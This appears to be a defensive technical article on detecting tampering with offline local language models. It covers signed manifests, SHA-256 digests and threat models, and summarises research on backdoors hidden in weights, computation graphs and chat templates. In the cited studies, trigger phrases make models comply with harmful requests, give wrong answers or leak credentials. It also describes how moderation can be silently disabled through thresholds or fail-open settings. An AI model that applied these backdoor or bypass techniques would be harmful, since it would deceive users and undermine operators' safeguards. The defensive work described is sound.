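# Checking locally run language models for tampering on offline hardware

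## What is checked, against whom, and what a signature proves

Checking the integrity of a local language model means establishing that the files and settings on a machine are the ones its operator approved. These checks are needed for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers produced by training) for anyone to download and run. Organisations choose such models when data must stay on the premises or a site has no dependable connection. An organisation that runs its own copy has to look after the weights itself, as a provider would in its own data centre, and an offline machine has no outside server to compare the copy with. Most of the methods come from ordinary software distribution. Model files are harder to deal with than ordinary programs because they are very large and nobody can read their contents. A small text file stored next to the weights can also change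 the answers as much as the weights do.

As an example, a water utility keeps a maintenance assistant on a small offline computer in a pumping station, where it answers technicians' questions from the station's manuals. Its model has about seven billion weights, which would take up 14 gigabytes at sixteen bits each. The utility therefore uses a quantized model, a copy that stores the weights at lower precision. At four bits each, they take up 3.5 gigabytes, plus some overhead. Such a machine is slow but usable. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) measured a median of 50 seconds per answer with a 4-bit model of this size on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card.

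A tampering check should cover the whole release, which is the complete set of weights, templates, prompts, moderation layer, retrieval data and software that the utility has approved to run together. Suppose a technician asks how tight the bolts on a pump housing should be. The moderation layer, which consists of classifiers, rules and thresholds, screens the question. The software then adds matching passages from the manuals and a system prompt, which contains the utility's standing instructions for the assistant. The chat template, a small program that usually ships in the model file, combines the question, passages and prompt into the single text that the model reads. The model produces an answer, and the moderation layer screens it before the technician sees it. Every step depends on a file or setting that somebody could change. A wrong number in the manual or an extra instruction in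 the template can give the technician a bad answer even if nobody has touched the weights.

### Digests, signatures and the manifest

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short output of fixed length, called its digest. SHA-256, a common choice for model files, produces a digest of 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. It is specified in *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which a 2015 edition replaced without technical changes. *Secure Hash Standard* calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. Someone who wants to pass off an altered weight file as the original needs two different files with the same digest, one of which, the original, is already fixed. The odds of an accidental match are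 one in 2^256, or roughly one in 10^77.

A toy release of three files shows the mechanism. The weights file holds the letters "abc", the template holds the word "hello", and the moderation file holds the single character 1, meaning "on".

| File | Content | SHA-256 digest (first 8 of 64 characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | abc | ba7816bf |
| Template | hello | 2cf24dba |
| Moderation | 1 | 6b86b273 |

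Somebody now changes the 1 to a 0. In the file, a single bit differs. The digest becomes 5feceb66…, and 14 of its first 32 bits have flipped, about what two unrelated files would give. The digest therefore reveals that the file has changed and offers no hint of how much, or to what effect. (Anyone can reproduce these values, provided the files have no line break at the end. A line break is a change like any other.)

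*Caleta* (Fisa, 2026), a company preprint without peer review, applies the same procedure to real models. It describes a checking layer around llama.cpp, a widely used program for running quantized models. The test file, a 4-bit Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, has 491,400,032 bytes and a SHA-256 digest that begins 74a4da8c. The layer reads the file in blocks of one mebibyte, 469 in this case, so checking a large model takes no more memory than checking a small one. It starts the model only if the file's length and SHA-256 digest both match the expected values.

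This does not establish where *h* came from. An intruder who can rewrite the moderation file can probably also rewrite a list of digests in the same folder. Fisa states that a digest shows a match with an expected value but cannot identify who supplied that value.

A public-key signature uses two mathematically related keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a piece of data. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can use that key to create a new one. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, a signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since.

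In practice the signer writes a manifest, a list of the release's parts with the digest of each, and signs that list instead of signing the three files separately. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes such a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, with a list of files and their hashes and one signature over the entire manifest. The signature is in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. Signing the list also ties the parts together. If each file had only its own signature, someone could pair this month's weights with last year's template, and each file would still pass.

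A manifest covers only the parts it lists, so changes to anything else go unnoticed, and such gaps are common. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes deployments whose operators sign the weights but not the templates and configuration files, which they regard as interface code that people will want to edit. Added files matter too, and the verifier in *BadEngram* (2026), a paper on planting backdoors in the memory components of newer models, rejects a release if any file is missing, added or modified.

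The machine also needs a public key to check the signature. It keeps the keys and certificates it accepts in a trust store, along with any that the operator has withdrawn. Some signing schemes avoid long-lived keys by having the signer log in to an online account and the verifier rely on public servers that record the event. An isolated site cannot reach those servers, so *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) has air-gapped clusters verify with keys or certificates against a private trust configuration.

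These checks make the toy attack harder. When the intruder changes the 1 to a 0, the moderation file no longer matches the manifest. If they write the new digest into the manifest, its signature no longer verifies. If they sign the manifest again with their own key, the signature is mathematically valid, but the key is not in the trust store. If they add the key to the trust store, every check passes. Replacing the program that does the checking would also work, with less effort. Every chain of checks ends in a root of trust, a key or component that the machine accepts without checking it against anything else, and the chain is only as strong as the protection around that root.

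### Four properties that people run together

Vendors and manuals use the word "verified" for several different findings. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis separate three layers: authenticity together with integrity, freshness, and content trust. A signature covers only the first. It helps to separate authenticity from integrity too, because a plain digest can establish integrity but not authenticity.

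Integrity means that the bytes are the same as when the list was made. A check establishes this only for the moment it runs. Caleta, for instance, does not rule out that someone replaces the model file after the check and before llama.cpp loads it. Authenticity means that the list comes from the signer it names. A digest copied from a web page establishes integrity only relative to that page, and if the page is forged, the digest will match the forged model.

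A signature remains valid after a newer release comes out, so freshness has to be checked separately. Suppose the utility signed a release in January, found a fault in its template, and signed a corrected one in April. In October someone reinstalls the January release from an old USB drive. Integrity and authenticity both hold, because the bytes are unchanged and the signature is the utility's own, but the machine is running the faulty template again. This is called a rollback. In a freeze, the machine never receives the April release and keeps using the January one. Defending against either requires information beyond the signature, such as a version number that may only go up or an expiry date.

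Content trust means having grounds to believe that what the signer signed is correct and harmless. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) shows how this differs from authenticity by testing signed requirement lists that AI agents hand to one another. Verification failed for all 900 one-byte changes to the lists and all 600 signatures made with another agent's key, but it succeeded for all 129 lists corrupted before signing. The study didn't test model files, but the arithmetic of the signature is the same. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also saw a validly signed set of poisoned documents pass every check on their own device.

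The problem is worse for weights than for documents, because a person can at least read a document. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that even when a developer publishes the weights, data and training code, users have no practical way to confirm that the data and code produced those weights. Retraining is expensive and does not reproduce the same weights. A developer's signature on a model is good evidence of where the model came from, but it does not show whether the developer or someone on its staff put a backdoor in it. Curation and testing need to address that risk before anyone signs.

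### How cut off the machine is

Which of these properties are easy to maintain depends on connectivity. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, who both work for a firm that sells software in this field, propose five connectivity regimes. They say the scheme is not an established standard, but it is still a convenient way to specify what "offline" means in a given case.

| Regime | Connection | Where the model runs | How updates arrive |
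|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Permanent broadband | In the cloud, or partly there | Continuously, from the provider |
| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach | Locally, with the cloud as fallback | By frequent synchronisation |
| C2, offline-capable | Periodic | Locally | In scheduled windows |
| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way connection | Locally | As signed files over controlled channels or media |
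| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks | Locally, with everything installed beforehand | By hand, with verification before use |

The regimes are types of deployment and do not form a strict scale. C0 and C1 may have the same connection and differ only in where the model runs. A site with a data diode, a permanently installed gateway that passes data in only one direction, belongs to C3 because C4 requires a person to carry out every transfer.

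For the most connected systems, the main worry is data leaving over the network. At C3 and C4, the main worries are the update supply chain, removable media, insiders and covert channels. The pumping station is a C4 site if a technician brings each release on a USB drive. If the technician visits every three months and the utility withdraws a signing key the day after a visit, the station will accept releases signed with that key until the next visit, almost three months later.

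### Who might change it

The first attacker to consider is a redistributor, who may never come near the pumping station. They take a published model, alter it, and offer it under the original name, perhaps on a copy of the developer's download page. They can affect only what the utility downloads before it signs its own release. Zingg and colleagues note that comparing the file's hash with the original's exposes the swap, but that many users will not do it. A small team can make such alterations. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size as the utility's. When the trigger appeared while the model was running inside a coding tool, the model leaked project credentials.

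Malware reaches an offline machine on a USB drive or a service laptop. What it can change depends on the account it runs under. If that account can write to the model folder, the malware can replace files, even between the check and loading. It may not need to change any files, because llama.cpp also accepts options from environment variables, and Caleta strips the inherited ones before launch for this reason. Malware can also target the copy of the model in working memory, and a digest of the file on disk would not detect changes there. *AgenTEE* (2026), on running AI agents on edge devices, lists both runtime state and the weights as targets for attackers.

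An insider with administrator rights can change everything that software can change. That includes the release, the manifest, the trust store, the checking program, the logs and the system clock. If the private key is kept elsewhere, they cannot sign a release in the utility's name, but on a machine where they control the trust store they have no need to. Fisa puts privileged local attackers outside what Caleta claims to contain, and that is the honest position for any checker that runs as ordinary software on the machine it checks. Holding out against this person takes hardware they cannot reprogram, or a comparison that somebody else carries out on another machine. (The "malicious insider" in Zingg and colleagues is a different person, an employee of the model's developer. That employee's changes arrive inside the genuine release, with a valid signature.)

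Someone who has the hardware, such as a thief or a repair shop, can start the computer from their own drive or remove the storage and edit it elsewhere. File permissions don't prevent this, because the operating system that enforces them isn't running. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which uses a protected area of Arm processors to prevent theft of model weights, assumes an attacker who reads memory and flash storage directly or through misused peripheral devices. Tampering also requires write access, which on most small computers comes with possession of an unprotected drive.

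The last adversary is the local user who wants to remove the moderation layer. A technician with an ordinary account can do little more than ask the model questions. A customer who owns the device can do far more, and *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) assumes an attacker who owns the device and fully controls it. Such a user can also copy the weights to another computer and run them there without the moderation layer, while the original machine continues to pass every check. Zingg and colleagues say that nobody can enforce output filtering on local deployments once the weights are public.

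### Detecting a change and resisting one

In that last case, people confuse two lines of work because both go by names like "tamper resistance". In one, researchers try to train a model to keep its refusals through later fine-tuning, meaning further training on new examples. This work is for developers who publish weights and lose control of them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, notes that nobody can recall released weights and that fine-tuning can bypass their safeguards. The studies that Zingg and colleagues review find that removing those safeguards takes few resources.

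An operator who already has an approved copy can compare digests to check whether the machine still holds it. The comparison works equally well whether or not the model resists fine-tuning, since any retraining that alters a stored weight alters the digest. Resistance to fine-tuning would not help the utility if someone replaced its model with a different one or edited the template. A digest check detects both on the utility's own machine, provided that the manifest covers the template and that the checker and trust store are intact. It has no effect on a copy someone has taken home.

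## Listing every part that can change the model's answers

Before anyone signs a manifest, someone has to list every part it should cover. A practical way to do this is to follow one question through the machine and note every file, option and program that affects the answer. The list for the pumping station has nine kinds of part.

| Part | Where it usually is on disk | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
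| Weights | Most of the model file, or several numbered files | Make the model comply with requests it used to refuse |
| Tokenizer | Inside the model file, or a small file beside it | Show the technician one word in place of another |
| Computation graph | Inside the model file, or in the code of the inference software | Add a hidden step that switches off refusals |
| Chat template | Inside the model file, or a small text file beside it | Add an instruction that nobody typed |
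| System prompt | A text or settings file belonging to the application | Remove the rule that figures must come from the manuals |
| Moderation layer | A second model file, with policy and settings files | Let every message through |
| Retrieval data | A folder of documents and a search index | Supply a wrong bolt torque |
| Inference software | A program, its libraries and a launch script | Anything, including skipping the other parts |
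| Sampling settings | Launch options, or the application's own settings | Cut an answer off before its safety warning |

The station's model comes as a GGUF file, the single-file format that llama.cpp reads. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe its three sections in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. A short header gives the format version and the number of items that follow. The metadata follows as a series of named values, including the architecture settings, the tokenizer and the chat template. The rest of the file is the quantized weights, in named blocks called tensors. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in April 2026, and estimated that GGUF accounts for about 89.5% of the quantized models there.

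One digest of the whole GGUF file covers the weights, the tokenizer and the template. Other layouts put the tokenizer, the template and the default sampling settings in small text files next to the weights. An operator who signs only the large files misses all three.

### Weights, tokenizer and graph

The tokenizer is a table that converts text into numbers for the model and the model's output back into text. If someone swapped the entries for "open" and "closed", the weights would be unchanged and the model could produce exactly the same numbers as before, but the technician would read that a valve should be closed when the model's answer was "open".

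Weights can also come from outside the model file. llama.cpp can load an adapter, a small file of extra weights that it applies on top of the model's own. Loading an adapter doesn't change the model file, so the file's digest still matches. The launch options specify which adapter to load, which is one reason to include them in the manifest.

Very small changes to the weights can alter a model's behaviour. *BadEngram* looks at models with a memory component, a large table of learned values in which the model looks up a few entries based on the words in its input. The experiment changed six tensors in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights released in August 2026. These tensors control how the retrieved values enter the rest of the computation, and they hold 32.8 million weights, or 0.019% of the model. On 115 harmful requests from a public test set, the altered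 model complied with 47.8% when given a trigger phrase and 0.9% without it. A second altered copy, trained and tested on a different set, complied with 64.0% of 50 requests with the trigger and none without it. This second copy also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, so the tampering would be hard to notice in casual use.

The paper's signed-manifest verifier accepted the original model, rejected the altered one, and identified the six changed tensors. Checking only the memory table would have missed the alteration, because none of the table's entries had changed. Some designs distribute the table as a separate download, in which case the manifest must also record which model the table belongs to.

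*BadEngram* names three failures that the verifier cannot catch. The model may already have been malicious when the publisher signed it. An intruder may have taken over the signing system or the build process. Someone may change the weights in working memory after the check finishes. In all three cases the check passes, and its log looks the same as when nothing is wrong.

The computation graph is the sequence of operations that turns the input into an answer. Some formats, including ONNX, store it in the model file. Many companies use ONNX to move models between different kinds of software. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) edited the graphs of two small models without changing their trained weights. The added operations suppressed the model's refusals only after a trigger phrase appeared. On a set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3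 and from 0% to 70% for Llama 3.2 3B. The models ran about 1.2% slower, which added five milliseconds to the original 400, too little for a user to notice.

Schulz and colleagues write that traditional model checksums are ineffective against such edits, and they recommend hashing or signing the full graph. Their warning applies to checksums of the weights, since editing the graph does change an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the file that contains it. It is easy to check only the weights by mistake, because ONNX models above two gigabytes have to keep their weights in separate files, and the small graph file can look unimportant.

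llama.cpp builds the model's computation graph from its own code, according to an architecture name in the GGUF file's metadata. The file itself contains no graph, so tampering with the utility's graph would mean tampering with llama.cpp, which the digests of the program and its libraries would reveal.

### The chat template

The chat template is a program stored in a file that most people think of as data. To test how much damage it can do alone, Fogel and colleagues altered only the templates of 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. When a particular ordinary-sounding phrase appeared in a question, the altered template added a hidden instruction to the text that the model reads. Otherwise, it produced exactly the same text as the original.

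Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the phrase. On average, the models got 89.6% right with the original template and no phrase, and 14.8% right with the altered template and the phrase. The phrase or the altered template alone shifted accuracy by an average of at most 1.7 percentage points.

Individual models varied widely around the averages. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B, the same size as the utility's model, fell from 92.2% to 9.8%. Qwen3-4B still got 67.6% right. Fogel and colleagues observe that models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit this way, but they do not claim to have shown that one causes the other.

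The wrong answers were fluent and believable. One model named Sydney as the capital of Australia. A technician could just as easily miss a bolt torque that is 20% too high. The moderation layer is unlikely to catch such errors. The template adds its instruction after the input screen has checked the technician's question, so the screen never checks that instruction. The output screen checks the answer, but a wrong number doesn't violate any content policy.

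Altered templates can do more damage when a model operates tools. In one set of simulated office and banking tasks, they made Mistral-8B carry out the attacker's task in 61% of triggered runs, and Qwen3-8B in 19%. On a second benchmark, the rate for Mistral-8B was 83%. One defence, which warned the model against planted instructions, lowered this to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

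Fogel and colleagues also compared four inference programs, including llama.cpp, using only three of the 18 models, and found similar results on all four. The same result is plausible for the other models, since each program runs the template before the model starts computing. Switching to another inference program would not protect the utility.

The team uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face, where automatic scans for malware and unsafe code gave no warnings. The published evidence is a screenshot of one of these files, an altered Phi-4 model, after a completed scan. Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, also reported that a model's page displayed only the first file's template, so even a careful reader could miss a different template in another file in the same folder. Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. LM Studio, which makes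 a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for what they download.

There is little evidence so far of real attacks using poisoned templates. *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson's survey for the software company Splunk, found no malicious template in the metadata of roughly 156,000 public GGUF files. After removing duplicates and noise, he had about 50 templates left to inspect. A few months later, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in a much larger collection of files. Hodgkinson's survey is decent evidence that poisoned templates were rare in early 2026, but weaker evidence that there were none, and it does not cover a file that somebody altered on the utility's own USB drive. Fogel and Cohen work for Pillar Security, which sells a product for finding such templates.

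### Comparing a template with the original

Fogel and colleagues propose extracting the template from the downloaded file and comparing it with the one in the model developer's repository. Their tool first compares SHA-256 digests and, if these differ, prints the differences between the templates line by line. This helps because the malicious additions came to fewer than ten lines, which a person could easily miss when reading a template that can run to hundreds. A GGUF file may also contain more than one template, and the comparison has to include them all. Hodgkinson found separate entries for tool use and for the opening of a response.

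Comparing a template with the developer's original would also flag legitimate changes. Organisations add their own prompts, adjust the markers that separate speakers, or build in safeguards. Fogel and colleagues added safeguards themselves, and found that a safety-oriented template and system prompt together raised the refusal of malicious requests by 12.5% on average. They consider the comparison impractical at scale because it would raise too many false alarms. They also suggest scanning for suspicious patterns, but concede that a capable attacker could disguise the added lines.

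For a single organisation with one or two models, the false alarms are manageable. The utility makes the comparison once, when it takes in the model, and a named person accounts for every line that differs. The approved template then goes into the signed release. After that, the station compares its template with the approved one instead of the developer's original, and raises an alarm if there is any difference.

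*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* proposes a further check at the time of use. It covers the "wrapper", meaning the prompt template and the scripts that format the model's answer. The defence, called TIF-BAH, has two parts. A filter compares the wrapper in use with a trusted digest and blocks it if they differ. A header then records which wrapper ran and the filter's result, so an auditor can look them up later. The paper presents TIF-BAH as an addition to signing, and TIF-BAH works only if the operator starts with a clean copy of the wrapper.

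The filter evens out spaces before it computes the digest, so that harmless reformatting does not stop the system. The paper acknowledges that too strict a rule blocks harmless edits, while too loose a rule accepts edits that change the meaning. Spaces can affect meaning, because in some settings files the indentation decides which heading a value belongs to, and extra spaces in a template can end up in the text that the model reads. Nobody should be reformatting files at the pumping station, so the utility can require an exact match.

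### A hashing tool that leaves the template out

The llama.cpp project includes gguf-hash, a small tool for checking GGUF files, but its scope is easy to misread. It hashes the tensors and is meant to pass when only the metadata has changed. The documentation, llama.cpp's *llama-gguf-hash*, explains that ordinary hashing programs cover entire files, which is inconvenient for someone who wants to know whether the weights are the same after a metadata update.

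In the source code, Debian's *gguf-hash.cpp*, the program computes a digest of each tensor's data and adds the same data to a running digest for the whole model. Neither digest covers the metadata, but the tool prints the overall digest next to the file name, where it looks just like a digest of the complete file. The manual page, Debian's *llama-gguf-hash* (2026), lists no option for including the metadata.

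The next table compares this with an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the whole file.

| What somebody changed | Tensor digests from gguf-hash | SHA-256 of the whole GGUF file |
|---|---|---|
| One weight | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Tokenizer | Match | Mismatch |
| Chat template | Match | Mismatch |
| An adapter added in the launch options | Match | Match |
| Moderation threshold in a separate file | Match | Match |

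The manifest should record the whole-file digest. Tensor digests help identify what changed if that check fails. If the whole-file digest doesn't match but every tensor digest does, the change is outside the weights, most likely in the metadata. *BadEngram* compared a digest of every tensor and checked all metadata fields, which confirmed that only the six tensors had changed. When gguf-hash is used for security, it should be set to SHA-256. Its default, xxh64, is a fast hash that can detect accidental damage but does not protect against someone who deliberately constructs a match.

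### The parts around the model file

The system prompt is often a plain text file, but it may also be in the application's database or program code, and some templates contain a default prompt. The utility needs to find out which of these the model receives. If the signed file is one the application no longer uses, the signature check would pass even if someone had altered the prompt in use.

Retrieval data carries a similar risk. When the software prepares the manuals for searching, it usually cuts them into passages and stores copies of these in an index. The assistant answers from these copies. If someone changed a torque figure in the index but not in the manual, the assistant would give the wrong figure even though a technician who opened the manual would find the right one. The manifest therefore needs separate digests for the documents and the index. It also needs one for the embedding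 model, a small model that matches passages to a question, because a different embedding model would select different passages.

The inference software includes the main program, the libraries that do much of the calculation, and the launch script that controls how everything starts. A launch option can make llama.cpp load the chat template from a separate file, as Fogel and colleagues did in one of their demonstrations. The digest of the GGUF file still matches, but the template inside it is not used. The list also includes the utility's own application, because it assembles the prompt and formats the answer. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, altered wrappers changed the text after the model had finished, without changing the weights or the prompt.

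Sampling settings control how the program picks each word from the model's probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more frequent. A length limit can cut off the end of an answer, which in maintenance instructions is sometimes where the warning appears. Many programs also accept a bias list, which makes particular words more or less likely. With a strong enough bias against the word "not", the model would hardly ever write it. These settings may be in the launch options or in the requests that the application sends, so the manifest should include both. An application's request normally overrides the default.

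### Inside the moderation layer

An operator who wants to check the moderation layer has to distinguish at least five parts.

The first is the classifier that judges each message. Many classifiers are now language models themselves, with their own weights, tokenizer and chat template, so everything above applies to them too. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, an open-weight family from September 2025, has a version with 0.6 billion weights, which is small enough to run on a machine like the station's. It labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial. The software around it needs a setting for how to handle controversial text, and somebody can edit that setting.

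The policy text defines what a classifier screens for. In some products, the developer has trained the policy into the weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, instead takes a written policy that the operator supplies with each message. Deleting a paragraph from that policy can remove a category of screening without changing the classifier.

A threshold turns a score into a decision. For example, if a classifier gives the probability that a message is harmful, the software blocks the message when that probability reaches the threshold.

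The order of calls in the application's code determines which text the classifier receives. The classifier doesn't screen passages from the manuals if the software adds them after the technician's question has been screened, or a sentence that a formatting script adds to an answer after screening. Somebody could move a single call and leave the classifier with nothing important to examine.

The last item is the error setting, which determines whether the software blocks a message or lets it pass when a classifier crashes, runs out of memory or takes too long. Such failures are common on slow hardware. Suppose the station's classifier needs six seconds per message and the time limit is 30 seconds. If someone lowers the limit to one second, every call fails. With the error setting on "allow", all messages pass unscreened and nobody notices, whereas with "block" the assistant stops working and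 the technician reports it the same day. Blocking on error is therefore safer and also makes tampering easier to detect.

#### An example: every weight matches and nothing gets blocked

Suppose the utility's manifest lists the assistant's model file, the classifier's model file and the inference program, but not the moderation settings, because the station managers asked to be able to adjust them. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the software blocks a message when its score is at or above the threshold, which the utility has set to 0.50. The scores below are invented.

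| Message | Score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.97 | Threshold 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How tight should the housing bolts be? | 0.02 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| How do I silence the pressure alarm for good? | 0.58 | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| How do I run the pump with its safety cut-out disabled? | 0.91 | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| How could someone contaminate the supply? | 0.98 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

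Suppose someone changes the blocking threshold in the settings file from 0.50 to 1.01. No score can reach 1.01, so the software stops blocking messages. At the next start-up, the signature on the manifest verifies and all three digests match, because none of them covers the settings file. The classifier still gives the last message a score of 0.98, and an inspector who looks at the log finds a sensible score for every message.

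The only trace is that the software no longer blocks any messages. At a station where it normally blocks one a month, that could go unnoticed for a long time. An edit to 0.97 would be even harder to spot, because the most obvious test message would still be blocked while the two dangerous maintenance questions would get through.

One more line in the manifest would have exposed either edit at the next start-up. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, a signature over the complete bundle, including its settings, also blocks the attack by construction.

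### A complete sample manifest

The manifest below covers all nine parts. Its digests are invented and shortened to eight characters. A real manifest would include all 64 characters of each digest, along with the length of each file.

```
Release:       pump-assistant
Version:       14
Approved:      2026-10-05
Expires:       2027-04-05
Algorithm:     SHA-256, whole files
Other files:   refuse to start, except site/site.json

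DIGEST     FILE                         COVERS
9c41e7d2   model/assistant-7b-q4.gguf   weights, tokenizer, chat template
51f0ab38   prompt/system.txt            system prompt
e27d906c   retrieval/manuals.zip        source documents
0b8f43a1   retrieval/index.db           search index, stored passages
c6d2195e   retrieval/embedder.gguf      model that selects passages
7ae80f14   moderation/guard.gguf        classifier, its tokenizer and template
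38b5c2f9   moderation/policy.txt        policy text
d4109e67   moderation/rules.json        thresholds, time limits, error behaviour
a93c71b0   bin/llama-server             inference program
62fe058d   lib/libllama.so              library that builds the graph
1e94d7a6   lib/libggml.so               library that does the arithmetic
f815d3ca   app/assistant                prompt assembly, order of calls, formatting
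2d67b94e   run/launch.json              launch options, sampling, adapters (none)
b05ae1f3   run/site-limits.json         what a site may change, and how far
```

The signature covers the whole text, including the lines at the top. The version number and expiry date address the rollback and freeze problems. The line about other files is there because the program could load an extra library from the right folder in place of a listed one when it starts.

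The launch options appear as a file because a manifest cannot contain the digest of something that exists only as a typed command. The start-up program should read its options only from that file. The entry "adapters (none)" is there to make the absence of adapters part of what the utility approved.

The list omits the operating system, its drivers and the checking program itself, all of which could change the answers. An earlier stage of start-up has to verify them before the checking program runs.

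### Settings that must stay editable on site

Some values differ between stations, and if the manifest makes daily work impossible, somebody will switch off the check. The utility therefore needs a rule for exceptions. One workable rule is that a setting may remain editable only if the people who approved the release would have accepted every value the release permits for it.

In the sample, the editable values are in an unsigned file, *site/site.json*, and their limits are in *run/site-limits.json*, which the manifest covers. The application reads only the settings named in the limits file and checks each value against its permitted range.

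| Setting | Signed default | What the site may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Screen brightness | 70% | 20% to 100% |
| Language of the menus | English | English or Welsh |
| Station name | None | One of the names on a signed list |
| Moderation threshold | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.50 |

A manager can make the screening stricter but never looser than the approved value. The threshold has a lower limit because a value of zero would block every message. If someone now enters 1.01, the application rejects it, goes back to the signed default of 0.50 and records the attempt. Going back to the default is better than refusing to start, since a typing error should not leave the technician without an assistant.

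Free text needs more caution than numbers. If the application inserts the station's name into the system prompt, anyone who can edit the name can give the model instructions. A range check can't prevent this, so the table limits the name to entries from a signed list. Text that people must be able to write freely, such as a contact number, can appear on the screen without going into the prompt.

Local notes and documents do not fit the rule, because nobody can approve in advance everything a technician might write. The utility can display them separately, outside the model's input, until someone has reviewed them and added them to the next signed release. This is slow at a station visited every three months. But if the model uses unreviewed notes, anyone who can write a note can change its answers.

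The approvers also have to consider combinations, because two settings that are each harmless at their limits may cause trouble together, such as a short answer length and a language that needs more words. Trying all 16 combinations of four settings with two extremes each is feasible, but 20 such settings have more than a million combinations, which is a good reason to keep the list short. The application should also record a digest of the site file at every start, so that the next visitor can see whether anyone has changed it.

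## Why testing the answers cannot replace comparing digests

Keeping such a manifest complete takes effort, so the utility might prefer to ask the assistant questions with known answers and check that it still gets them right. This requires no keys, and it tests the answers the technician relies on, which depend on all nine parts, including any missing from the manifest. But people easily miss a decline in a model's answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs that made Anthropic's Claude models respond worse in 2025. At their peak the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model, yet they went unnoticed for weeks.

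### Six alterations and three judges

In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark DIB-Bench to measure how often an altered system passes a test of its answers. They divided the system into six parts and made six tampered versions, each with one part changed. In one version the system prompt contained an unauthorised override, and in another a different model ran under the original's name.

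Every version, along with an unaltered one, did the same 120 tasks, which involved answering from a supplied text, applying a policy, choosing a tool, keeping a secret, and responding to planted check questions. Seven versions, three pairs of models and three random seeds gave 7,560 scored answers. Fixed rules scored the answers first, and then two language models judged them: Qwen3-8B, which ran locally, and GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The table shows the percentage of answers that each accepted.

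| Part changed | Fixed rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Model | 95.2 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
| System prompt | 95.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Tool definitions | 92.7 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Retrieval data | 89.0 | 87.7 | 94.6 |
| Software dependencies | 97.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Code that edits the finished answer | 61.9 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
| Average of the six changes | 88.6 | 89.3 | 94.1 |
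| Clean minus average | 9.0 | 10.6 | 5.6 |

A digest comparison on the same systems accepted every clean version and rejected every tampered one. This was certain in advance because the manifest listed all six parts. The judges' results are more informative because they show that most answers from a tampered system look fine.

### Do stronger judges see less?

Su and colleagues conclude that stronger judges are worse at detecting tampering, since acceptance of tampered outputs rises with judge strength from 88.6% to 89.3% and then to 94.1%. They explain that a more capable judge is better at recognising a correct answer, and that many answers from a tampered system are correct. The explanation is convincing, but the ranking is less so, because a judge that accepted everything would have the highest acceptance rate. The difference in acceptance between clean and tampered outputs, in the last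 row of the table, is more useful.

By that measure, Qwen3-8B was slightly better than the fixed rules at telling the two apart, and GPT-5-nano was worse. About two-thirds of GPT-5-nano's shortfall against the rules comes from a single alteration, the code that edits the finished answer. GPT-5-nano also ran at its minimal reasoning setting. Two language models are too few to establish a trend, and neither is large. The experiment does support the more modest claim that replacing the rules with a language model gave the operator little or no extra protection.

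Asking a judge to look for tampering did not help either. When Su and colleagues told GPT-5-nano to flag signs that a system had departed from its declared policy, it flagged 54.0% of clean outputs, 52.6% of those with a tampered prompt, and 51.2% of those with changed dependencies. A stricter set of rules separated clean from tampered outputs better, by 12.3 points, but only 85.4% of clean outputs passed. With a pass mark of 90%, the unaltered version therefore failed along with all six tampered ones.

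The answers did reveal tampering when a question happened to test the changed behaviour. The altered editing code passed none of the secret-keeping tasks or planted check questions under the standard rules, and the altered tool definitions passed 64% of the tool-choice tasks. On most other kinds of task, acceptance stayed near 100%. Complete coverage is therefore much harder to achieve with test questions than with a manifest, because the utility can list the files on a machine but not everything a technician might ask. If the manuals contain 2,000 torque figures and the test asks about 50 of them, the test has a 2.5% chance of including a single figure altered in the search index.

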